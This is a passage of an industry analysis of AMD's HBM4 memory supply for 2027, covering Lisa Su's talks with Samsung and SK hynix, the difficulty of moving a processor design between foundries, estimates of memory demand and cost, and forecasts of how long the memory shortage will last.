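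The Broadcom deal makes Chosun Biz's account more believable but weakens AMD's position. Broadcom helps large technology companies design their own AI chips, which also need HBM. If Samsung favours foundry customers when it allocates memory, Broadcom now has a much better claim than AMD.

AMD may be able to bring Samsung's foundry some work without moving any processor production there. The base chip at the bottom of an HBM4 stack is a logic chip, and Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre foundry process, so every HBM4 stack AMD buys from Samsung already includes a foundry product. Wang (2026), in *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies*, cites a 3 November report in the Korean newspaper Maeil Business that Samsung planned to make base chips for AMD's HBM at its second factory in Taylor, Texas. AMD would account for most of the factory's planned output, and Nvidia would be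 another customer. Samsung hasn't confirmed either company's orders.

### Why a processor can't move quickly

AMD can't send a TSMC design to Samsung and ask for the same chip. Each foundry has its own rules for the shapes and spacing of transistors and wires, and its own library of standard circuits. The logical design, which specifies what the processor computes, can mostly stay the same. The physical design has to be redone:

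1. Engineers rebuild the layout from Samsung's circuits. They then check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip gets too hot or draws too much power.
2. AMD obtains or designs new versions of specialized circuits, such as those that exchange data with memory. These are sensitive to the manufacturing process, so engineers usually test them on trial chips first.
3. Samsung makes a set of masks, the patterned plates that project the design onto the wafer. A full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and a serious mistake means replacing some of them.
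4. The first wafers take several months. AMD tests the chips, corrects faults and often has to repeat the step.
5. Server makers and cloud companies test the finished processor before they order it in volume.

For a large processor, all this usually takes two to three years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Making the same product at both foundries would also mean paying for two physical designs, and the two sets of chips may differ slightly in speed and power use.

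A further risk is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer cost $20,000 and held 300 chips (both invented figures), each working chip would cost about $83 at a yield of 80% and $133 at 50%. Samsung would have to cut its wafer price by more than a third to make up the difference, and AMD would still have fewer chips to sell.

AMD could avoid some of this by starting with a product it hasn't yet designed for TSMC. The memorandum's reference to "next-generation AMD products" suggests this approach. AMD also builds many of its processors from several smaller chips, so Samsung could make one of those chips while TSMC makes the rest.

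손인준 presented a forecast on 6 October in which Samsung would make AMD gaming graphics chips, along with laptop and server processors, on its 2-nanometre process from the first half of 2028. If the work takes two to three years, AMD can meet that date only if it has already started. The forecast doesn't include AI accelerators, the product Chosun Biz mentioned in March. Either way, a Samsung order would not increase AMD's processor supply in 2027. AMD would be promising orders for 2028 or later in exchange for memory it needs much sooner.

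### SK hynix

Su met SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, on 7 October, before the gaming event. It was their first meeting in South Korea, and Su hadn't met SK hynix on her March visit, according to Herald Economy. *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화* (윤 and 임, 2026) gives the location only as Seoul.

*AMD 리사 수 방한, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 만난다* (고, 2026) reports that the meeting's agenda was HBM4 and other high-performance memory. Su confirmed to reporters that the meeting took place but gave no agenda or result. None of the Korean accounts mentions a contract.

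That day, Su praised the support AMD was getting from Samsung and SK hynix. Her remark suggests that SK hynix supplies some of AMD's HBM4, but it doesn't establish that SK hynix's HBM4 is in the racks AMD is shipping, because "support" could also mean samples, engineering help or DDR5 for the servers.

AMD and SK hynix have worked together on HBM longer than AMD and Samsung have. They jointly developed the first HBM, which SK hynix completed in 2014, and AMD used it in a graphics card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, in 2015. Nvidia later became a far more important customer for SK hynix than AMD was. Wang and Chen report in *Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia, targets early 2026 shipments* that Nvidia had reserved its 2026 supply of HBM4 from SK hynix by November 2025. Only a week after reserving it, Nvidia invited Samsung to negotiate.

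In December, Tsai reported in *Samsung nears deal to supply over 30% of Nvidia's HBM4 memory* that Samsung was close to a deal to supply more than 30% of Nvidia's HBM4 for 2026. That would leave less than 70% for SK hynix and Micron. The exact split isn't public, but 권 and 황 also say SK hynix's HBM sales are weighted towards Nvidia, while Samsung is trying to sell to several large customers. They suggest this is one reason Su spent much longer at Samsung.

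SK hynix might still have HBM4 that suits AMD better than Nvidia. Its HBM4 had trouble with data signals, which are generally harder to keep clean at higher speeds, and AMD's MI455X runs each stack more slowly than Nvidia's Rubin does. There are no reports that AMD and SK hynix discussed this, and AMD would have to approve the stacks before using them.

Micron's role in AMD's HBM4 supply is unclear. It supplied HBM3E for AMD's previous generation of accelerators, but AMD hasn't named it as an HBM4 supplier for the MI455X. Its absence from Su's October trip means little, because she was visiting Asia and Micron is based in Idaho.

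### How strong AMD's bargaining position is

AMD is a useful customer for the memory makers, but none of them needed it urgently in 2026. Nvidia agreed to pay SK hynix a price in the mid-$500s per stack, according to industry sources cited by Wang and Chen. At $550, the 600,000 stacks for Oracle's order of 50,000 accelerators would cost $330 million, about 4% of Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue. AMD probably pays more per stack than Nvidia did, since it buys less and prices have risen, but even at twice the price the order would be small for Samsung.

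AMD mattered more to Samsung when Samsung was struggling to sell HBM to Nvidia. TrendForce relayed a Korean report from that time that Samsung had built a strong HBM business with AMD instead. Samsung has since recovered. It shipped its first mass-produced HBM4 in February 2026 and had passed $1 billion in HBM4 revenue by late June, while its share of Nvidia's orders grew, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Seizes Early Lead in HBM4 Revenue 'Billion-Dollar Milestone'* (2026). Earlier that month, Jun met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to discuss the next two versions, HBM4E and HBM5.

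Su said in Seoul that AMD had no choice but to depend on the Korean supply chain, according to Herald Economy. Buyers don't usually admit this on the day they are negotiating, although AMD's dependence was already well known.

AMD is more valuable to the memory makers as a long-term customer. A maker that sells most of its HBM to Nvidia could be hurt badly if Nvidia's sales fall or Nvidia demands lower prices, and a second large customer reduces that risk. That gives SK hynix a reason to want AMD's business, perhaps a stronger one than Samsung has. It also helps explain why Su talked about working with both companies for three to five years and over several generations of HBM. Although AMD won't match Nvidia's volume in 2027, it can promise to keep buying in 2030, when new factories may have ended the shortage.

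Having SK hynix as an alternative would also help AMD resist Samsung's foundry request, if Samsung is making one. SK hynix has no advanced foundry, so it has no reason to ask for processor orders. But it is an alternative only if it has HBM4 left to sell after supplying Nvidia.

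## The expected new round of memory purchases and AMD's 2027 forecast

Around the time of Su's trip, several journalists expected AMD to buy more memory from the Korean makers. AMD never announced a new round of purchases, and the expectation doesn't seem to come from a named analyst. If AMD sells $30 billion of Instinct accelerators in 2027, all of them in Helios racks, it will use about 5.2 million stacks of HBM4. In early December AMD told investors that the supply of memory and other parts supported its 2027 growth forecast, so by then it had probably reserved most of what it needed.

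### Who expected AMD to buy more

On 30 September, a week before Su reached Seoul, *Samsung may clinch new deals* (Farooqui, 2026) raised the possibility of new memory purchases. The main evidence was the trip, since companies that need memory go to South Korea to get it. After Su's meetings on 7 October, Herald Economy wrote that AMD was strengthening its HBM supply before increasing its accelerator output, and 고 expected AMD's accelerator supply chain to grow. Tom's Hardware made the most specific claim, citing a Chosun Biz report that Su had come for additional HBM.

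These four articles agree because they start from the same facts: AMD had promised more accelerators for 2027, each MI455X needs twelve stacks, and AMD's chief executive was visiting two of the three companies that make the stacks. Their inference is sensible, but together they are hardly better evidence than any one of them would be alone.

In Seoul, Su talked more about the memory makers' factories than about AMD's orders. She said AMD was pressing its memory suppliers to expand as fast as possible and expected to work with them on several generations of HBM, according to the Chinese news site 观点网 in *AMD苏姿丰在首尔称三星SK海力士至关重要* (2026). New factories take years to build, so this pressure will bring AMD little extra memory in 2027.

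Asked about tight supply, Su said AMD was helping customers reduce the memory their programs use so they could do more computing later. For example, storing a model's weights at 4 bits each instead of 8 halves the space they need. This saves money in any market, but a supplier would also suggest it if it doubted it could get much more memory.

The new round of buying reported in the press was probably the ordinary negotiation for the following year, with larger volumes than before. In July, DIGITIMES's *2027年HBM報價估「翻倍上揚」 伺服器記憶體需求有增無減* (2026) reported that the industry expected memory makers to settle their 2027 HBM prices in the fourth quarter of 2026. Su arrived in the first week of that quarter. By early November, Samsung had finished its HBM negotiations for 2027 and AMD had confirmed its long-term agreements. If this was the ordinary negotiation, AMD had largely completed it within a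 month of the trip.

### How much HBM4 the 2027 forecast requires

On AMD's second-quarter earnings call, Su told analysts that an estimate of roughly $30 billion for 2027 Instinct revenue was "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue*. That gives a starting point for estimating how much memory AMD needs. With the press estimate of $5 million for a Helios rack, the calculation is:

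- $30 billion ÷ $5 million = 6,000 racks
- 6,000 racks × 72 = 432,000 accelerators
- 432,000 accelerators × 12 = about 5.2 million stacks
- 5.2 million stacks × 36 GB = about 187,000 TB of HBM4

The last three steps use AMD's published specifications. The first step is much less certain, because it assumes that the rack price is right, that AMD receives all of it, and that AMD sells no other accelerators.

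AMD will certainly also sell some accelerators that don't use HBM4, such as the MI355X, which uses the older HBM3E. HBM3E was reportedly on the agenda when Su met Samsung, so AMD probably expects to keep building that generation for a while. Every dollar of MI355X sales reduces the HBM4 estimate, but AMD still has to find HBM3E for those chips.

AMD probably also records less revenue than the full price of a rack. When HPE sells a Helios system, part of the money pays for HPE's work and for networking equipment. The Epyc processors in the rack may count as server revenue instead of Instinct revenue. American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the OpenAI and Meta warrants should reduce the revenue that AMD records. The less revenue AMD records per rack, the more racks and memory it takes to reach the same $30 billion.

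The table changes one assumption at a time. The alternative values are illustrative, except the $5.5 million rack price, which is the highest press estimate.

| Assumption | Racks | HBM4 stacks | HBM4 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, all Helios, $5 million per rack | 6,000 | 5.2 million | 187,000 TB |
| A rack brings in $5.5 million | 5,455 | 4.7 million | 170,000 TB |
| Older accelerators bring in a fifth of the revenue | 4,800 | 4.1 million | 149,000 TB |
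| AMD books $4 million per rack | 7,500 | 6.5 million | 233,000 TB |
| Instinct revenue is $45 billion | 9,000 | 7.8 million | 280,000 TB |

The sizes of the data centres that AMD's customers are planning suggest that the higher estimates are more realistic. The roughly 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would bring in $30 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt, the least that AMD's phrase "double-digit billions" allows, and $45 billion at $15 billion per gigawatt. Three gigawatts spread over 6,000 racks would also give each rack 500 kilowatts, probably about twice what it needs even with cooling. If customers fall behind schedule, AMD would need less memory in 2027 and more in 2028.

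AMD also has to buy HBM4 stacks months before it sells the finished accelerators. If its sales keep growing into 2028, it will have to take delivery of more HBM4 in 2027 than it sells in racks that year.

### What the memory might cost

Buying 5.2 million stacks at $550 each would cost about $2.9 billion, a little under a tenth of $30 billion. Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay SK hynix close to $550 a stack for 2026.

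The price for 2027 will be higher. DIGITIMES reported in a July headline that it could double, and attributed the expected increase to higher costs, better specifications and competition between HBM and DDR5. At double the price, AMD would pay $5.7 billion, or 19% of the revenue. If AMD did not charge its customers more, its gross margin on those racks would fall by nine to ten percentage points. That explains why AMD was already discussing with cloud companies how to share the increase.

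AMD would probably accept a large increase in memory prices rather than give up an order, because a missing memory stack delays an accelerator worth many times as much.

### AMD's share of the HBM supply

Bernstein estimated Samsung's and SK hynix's combined HBM revenue at $16.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If Micron's share was the same as in the second quarter, the three companies together sold about $20 billion of HBM in those three months. At $550 per stack, that is roughly 36 million stacks, and at that rate the industry would make about 145 million a year. AMD's 5.2 million stacks would be less than 4% of that annual total.

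That percentage is probably too low for HBM4. If the average stack sold for $1,100, annual output would be only 73 million stacks, and AMD would need about 7% of them. Much of that output is HBM3E, which AMD can't use in the MI455X. If half of the stacks were HBM4 (a guess), AMD would need 7–14% of the HBM4 stacks. Production should grow in 2027, which would reduce all these shares. AMD would therefore be an important buyer of HBM4, but far from the largest.

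AMD's 187,000 TB is less than 0.4% of the industry's DRAM sales, which come to about 50 million TB a year when third-quarter revenue is divided by Counterpoint's average price. At a trade ratio of three to one, it would take roughly 1% of the wafers. The memory makers have enough wafers for AMD's racks, but AMD needs a place in their production plans, and other buyers have been reserving those places since early 2026.

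In June, DIGITIMES's *CSP巨擘搶完2027記憶體LTA產能 AI動能再鎖定至2028* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies had already taken all the 2027 capacity that memory makers offered under long-term agreements. A few weeks earlier, according to PC Gamer's *The thing that gives me hope*, the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, had warned that most of the memory due to be made in 2026 and 2027 already had buyers.

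Samsung was still negotiating its 2027 HBM sales in October, so buyers can't have taken everything by June, and these reports don't necessarily mean that AMD was months too late. The June report probably concerned mainly DDR5 and other server memory, which cloud companies buy directly, whereas most HBM goes to the companies that design accelerators.

The cloud companies' contracts may even help AMD. Fully equipped, 6,000 Helios racks would need up to 216,000 TB of DDR5, which is more than the HBM4 they would contain. If Microsoft or Meta reserved DDR5 early, it can put some of it into Helios racks, and AMD doesn't have to worry about supplying that memory. A smaller customer without such a contract could have its accelerators but lack the DDR5 to complete the servers.

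By early October very little HBM for 2027 was left. Micron's Taiwanese managers told reporters on 1 October that agreements covered nearly all of the company's 2027 HBM supply, at better prices than in 2026, according to a news report that the blogger OvO234 (2026) reposted in *2027年、2028年記憶體供應市況將比今年更加吃緊*. A personal blog is a poor source, but the statement is consistent with what Micron's chief executive had just said about higher HBM prices for 2027. If AMD had arrived in Seoul that week without any HBM already reserved, it couldn't credibly have promised a large increase in accelerators.

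### What AMD's filings can and can't show

AMD's annual report, due in early 2027, will be the next check on these purchases. AMD's third quarter ended on 26 September 2026, ten days before Su spoke in Taipei, so the balance sheet for that quarter excludes anything she agreed in October. Comparing the second- and third-quarter filings can only show buying that happened before the trip, but that might include the Samsung contract, which Su called almost complete a month after the second quarter ended. If the companies signed it in August or September, AMD's obligations should have grown between the two filings.

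A large memory purchase can appear in the accounts in three places:

- Purchase commitments are orders that AMD must pay for. A contract with fixed volumes adds to them as soon as AMD signs it, long before any stacks arrive.
- Prepayments are money AMD has paid for goods it hasn't received. Memory makers can ask for them in return for reserving capacity.
- Inventory grows only when the stacks arrive, and shrinks again when AMD sells the accelerators.

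AMD's purchase commitments are the best early sign of a new round of memory purchases. If AMD signed a binding order for a year's worth of HBM4 for 6,000 racks, its commitments would rise by $2.9–5.7 billion. But AMD has usually reported its commitments as one total, made up largely of wafers and substrates, and it needs more of those in 2027 too. A $5 billion increase could therefore come from TSMC's wafers as easily as from Samsung's memory. An agreement that reserves capacity without obliging AMD to buy may not appear in the total.

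Inventory is an even weaker sign. AMD held $11.5 billion of inventory at the end of September. A three months' supply of HBM4, enough for a quarter of the 6,000 racks, would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion, or 6–12% of that total. AMD could have held that much HBM4 or almost none without making much difference to the total.

So the evidence that AMD reserved memory for 2027 consists of statements by the companies, including what AMD told investors in December.

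### The third quarter and the December outlook

AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter was 97% higher than a year earlier. AMD forecast that total revenue would grow 27% to about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, which implies third-quarter revenue of about $13.4 billion. Hsiao reports that on the earnings call AMD stressed demand for processors that run AI agents and support accelerators.

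AMD therefore expected revenue to grow by about $3.6 billion in a single quarter. Little of that can come from PCs, because AMD was planning for lower PC shipments. If all the growth came from Helios racks, at $5 million each, AMD would sell about 720 more racks than in the third quarter, with about 620,000 stacks of HBM4. The real number is probably smaller, since server processors were also selling well. Selling 6,000 racks in 2027 would mean an average of 1,500 racks and 1.3 million stacks per quarter. AMD would have to more than double its use of HBM4 from the highest level implied by its fourth-quarter forecast, unless older accelerators make up a good part of the $30 billion.

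At the UBS conference in early December, AMD projected that its server revenue would double in 2027 and that its AI accelerator business would grow even faster, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth*. AMD also said the available memory, substrates and advanced packaging supported this forecast.

AMD was still working to secure enough memory in October, so the December statement suggests that it had since made progress. The statement doesn't show how much of the supply was under contract, and AMD had reason to sound confident in front of investors. But those investors will criticize AMD a year later if it misses such a specific forecast, which makes the statement more meaningful than a general promise of growth.

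Papermaster was less confident about the industry. He said it was short of memory and that this could slow the server market. The shortage is a limited problem for AMD's accelerators as long as AMD has its own HBM4. Its Epyc processors depend much more on the rest of the market, because customers have to find the DDR5 themselves.

Suppose AMD's processors are in 40 of every 100 servers sold (an invented figure), and the supply of DDR5 allows the market to grow by 20%, to 120. To double its unit sales, AMD would have to be in 80 of those servers. Its competitors would fall from 60 servers to 40, a very large shift for one year.

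Higher prices would make AMD's forecast much easier to meet. If AMD's average price per processor rose by 40%, its processors would need to be in only 57 of the 120 servers to double its revenue. Using less memory per server would also help. If each server used 20% less DDR5, the same supply would be enough for 150 servers. AMD urged customers in July not to buy more memory than their programs use, and its 2027 forecast is another reason for it to repeat that advice.

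### How long the shortage might last

Most company forecasts at the end of 2026 had the shortage lasting into 2028 or beyond. They differ partly because one executive is describing the gap between supply and demand, another the wait for a delivery, and a third the price.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in September that the memory shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Intel sells processors to PC and server makers, so it benefits if they order early. It can also attribute weak PC sales to the shortage rather than to its products. But Tan's warning was close to the general view in the industry. Several companies in the memory supply chain had told DIGITIMES the same thing in June, and Micron's chief executive agreed on 30 September.

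HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said memory shortages could continue through at least the second half of 2028. He also said HPE had to wait more than 40 weeks for some memory components, EconoTimes reports. HPE sells servers and wants customers to order now, but it also buys a lot of memory, and buyers don't usually predict years of shortage because doing so gives suppliers more bargaining power. The 40-week wait is more useful than the forecast because it was already happening. A part that takes 40 weeks must be ordered by late March 2027 to arrive before the end of the year. If AMD's customers face the same wait, whether AMD's server revenue can double will depend largely on orders placed in the early months of 2027.

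The longest forecast came from some memory suppliers, who, according to Papermaster, expected the shortage to last through 2030. These suppliers profit if customers believe the forecast, because those customers are more likely to sign five-year contracts at high prices. Acer's chairman had accused memory makers of this kind of exaggeration.

AMD's own public forecasts were for a shorter shortage. In its July advice to server buyers, AMD wrote that it expected the constraints to last several quarters, and McAfee expected pressure on DDR5 supplies into 2028, according to DIGITIMES. "Several quarters" from July 2026 could end in 2027 or 2028. AMD was trying to persuade customers not to wait for lower prices, so it needed the shortage to sound long enough to make waiting pointless. But the prospect of a shortage until 2030 might have made them give up on new servers altogether.

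The forecasts for 2027 are the most reliable. When AMD spoke at the UBS conference, 2027 was a few weeks away, buyers had reserved most of the HBM, and a factory still far from finished couldn't add much supply in time. Forecasts for 2030 are less certain because suppliers can't know how many AI data centres companies will build that year, and a factory begun in 2026 could be running at full capacity by then.

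### Doubts about the memory cycle

Memory makers have a long history of building too much capacity. McAfee told PC Gamer that they make billions when demand exceeds supply and lose billions when it doesn't. A factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so when demand weakens, each maker keeps producing and cuts its prices. They then all stop adding capacity, which leads to the next shortage.

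Memory makers were building again in 2026. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, announced a chip investment plan of 800 trillion won, or more than $500 billion, at the end of June. Memory shares swung as investors worried about a new glut, according to TechNews' *韓國砸 17 兆擴產嚇壞記憶體股？* (2026). PC Gamer reported that SK hynix expected its new HBM plants in Cheongju, South Korea, and in Indiana to be working by late 2028.

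This new capacity is a strong argument against a shortage lasting through 2030, but it may come too late to prevent one in 2027. TechNews' *記憶體晶片短缺暫時無解，消費性電子產品將替 AI 產業買單* (2026) reported in June that new American factories were at least a year from production, and that security concerns kept foreign buyers from making full use of Chinese capacity. According to OvO234, Micron's Taiwanese managers said in October that equipment deliveries were now the main limit on their new production lines.

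Investors also had doubts. Memory makers' shares fell sharply when chip stocks dropped in August. On 7 October, SK hynix and Samsung were still about 30% below their July highs, although the wider chip index had begun to recover in the second half of September, MarketWatch reports.

Share prices could fall that far even if investors still expected memory to be scarce in 2027. Suppose a memory maker earns $100 billion a year during a shortage and $20 billion a year afterwards (invented figures, with no allowance for interest). Over ten years, it earns $600 billion if the shortage lasts five years and $440 billion if it lasts three. Investors who cut their estimate from five years to three should value the company 27% lower, even though they expect the same profits in 2027. The August fall is therefore reasonable evidence that investors doubted the shortage would last through 2029 and 2030,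 but very weak evidence about AMD's supply for the coming year.

By November some memory sellers were also cautious. Transcend's chairman expected prices to level off. Arthur Chiao, the chairman of the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond, warned that there should be limits to prices and profits, according to DIGITIMES. Winbond gains from high prices, so his warning is more credible than it would be from a PC maker. Chiao may have been worried that expensive memory would drive customers away. By June Apple had already announced higher prices for its new products, TechNews reported, and customers who keep their old phones or laptops leave a little more memory for other buyers.

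A fall in memory prices would help AMD sell processors but could leave it paying more than competitors for HBM4. With cheaper DDR5, customers could afford to build more PCs and servers with Ryzen and Epyc processors. But a long-term agreement signed in the autumn of 2026 fixes AMD's HBM4 supply at a time when sellers could demand very high prices. If TrendForce is right that memory prices will fall in 2028, and if the agreements don't let AMD's price fall with them, AMD will pay more for its stacks than a competitor that signs later. On 5.2 million stacks, every $100 difference per stack would cost AMD about $520 million a year.
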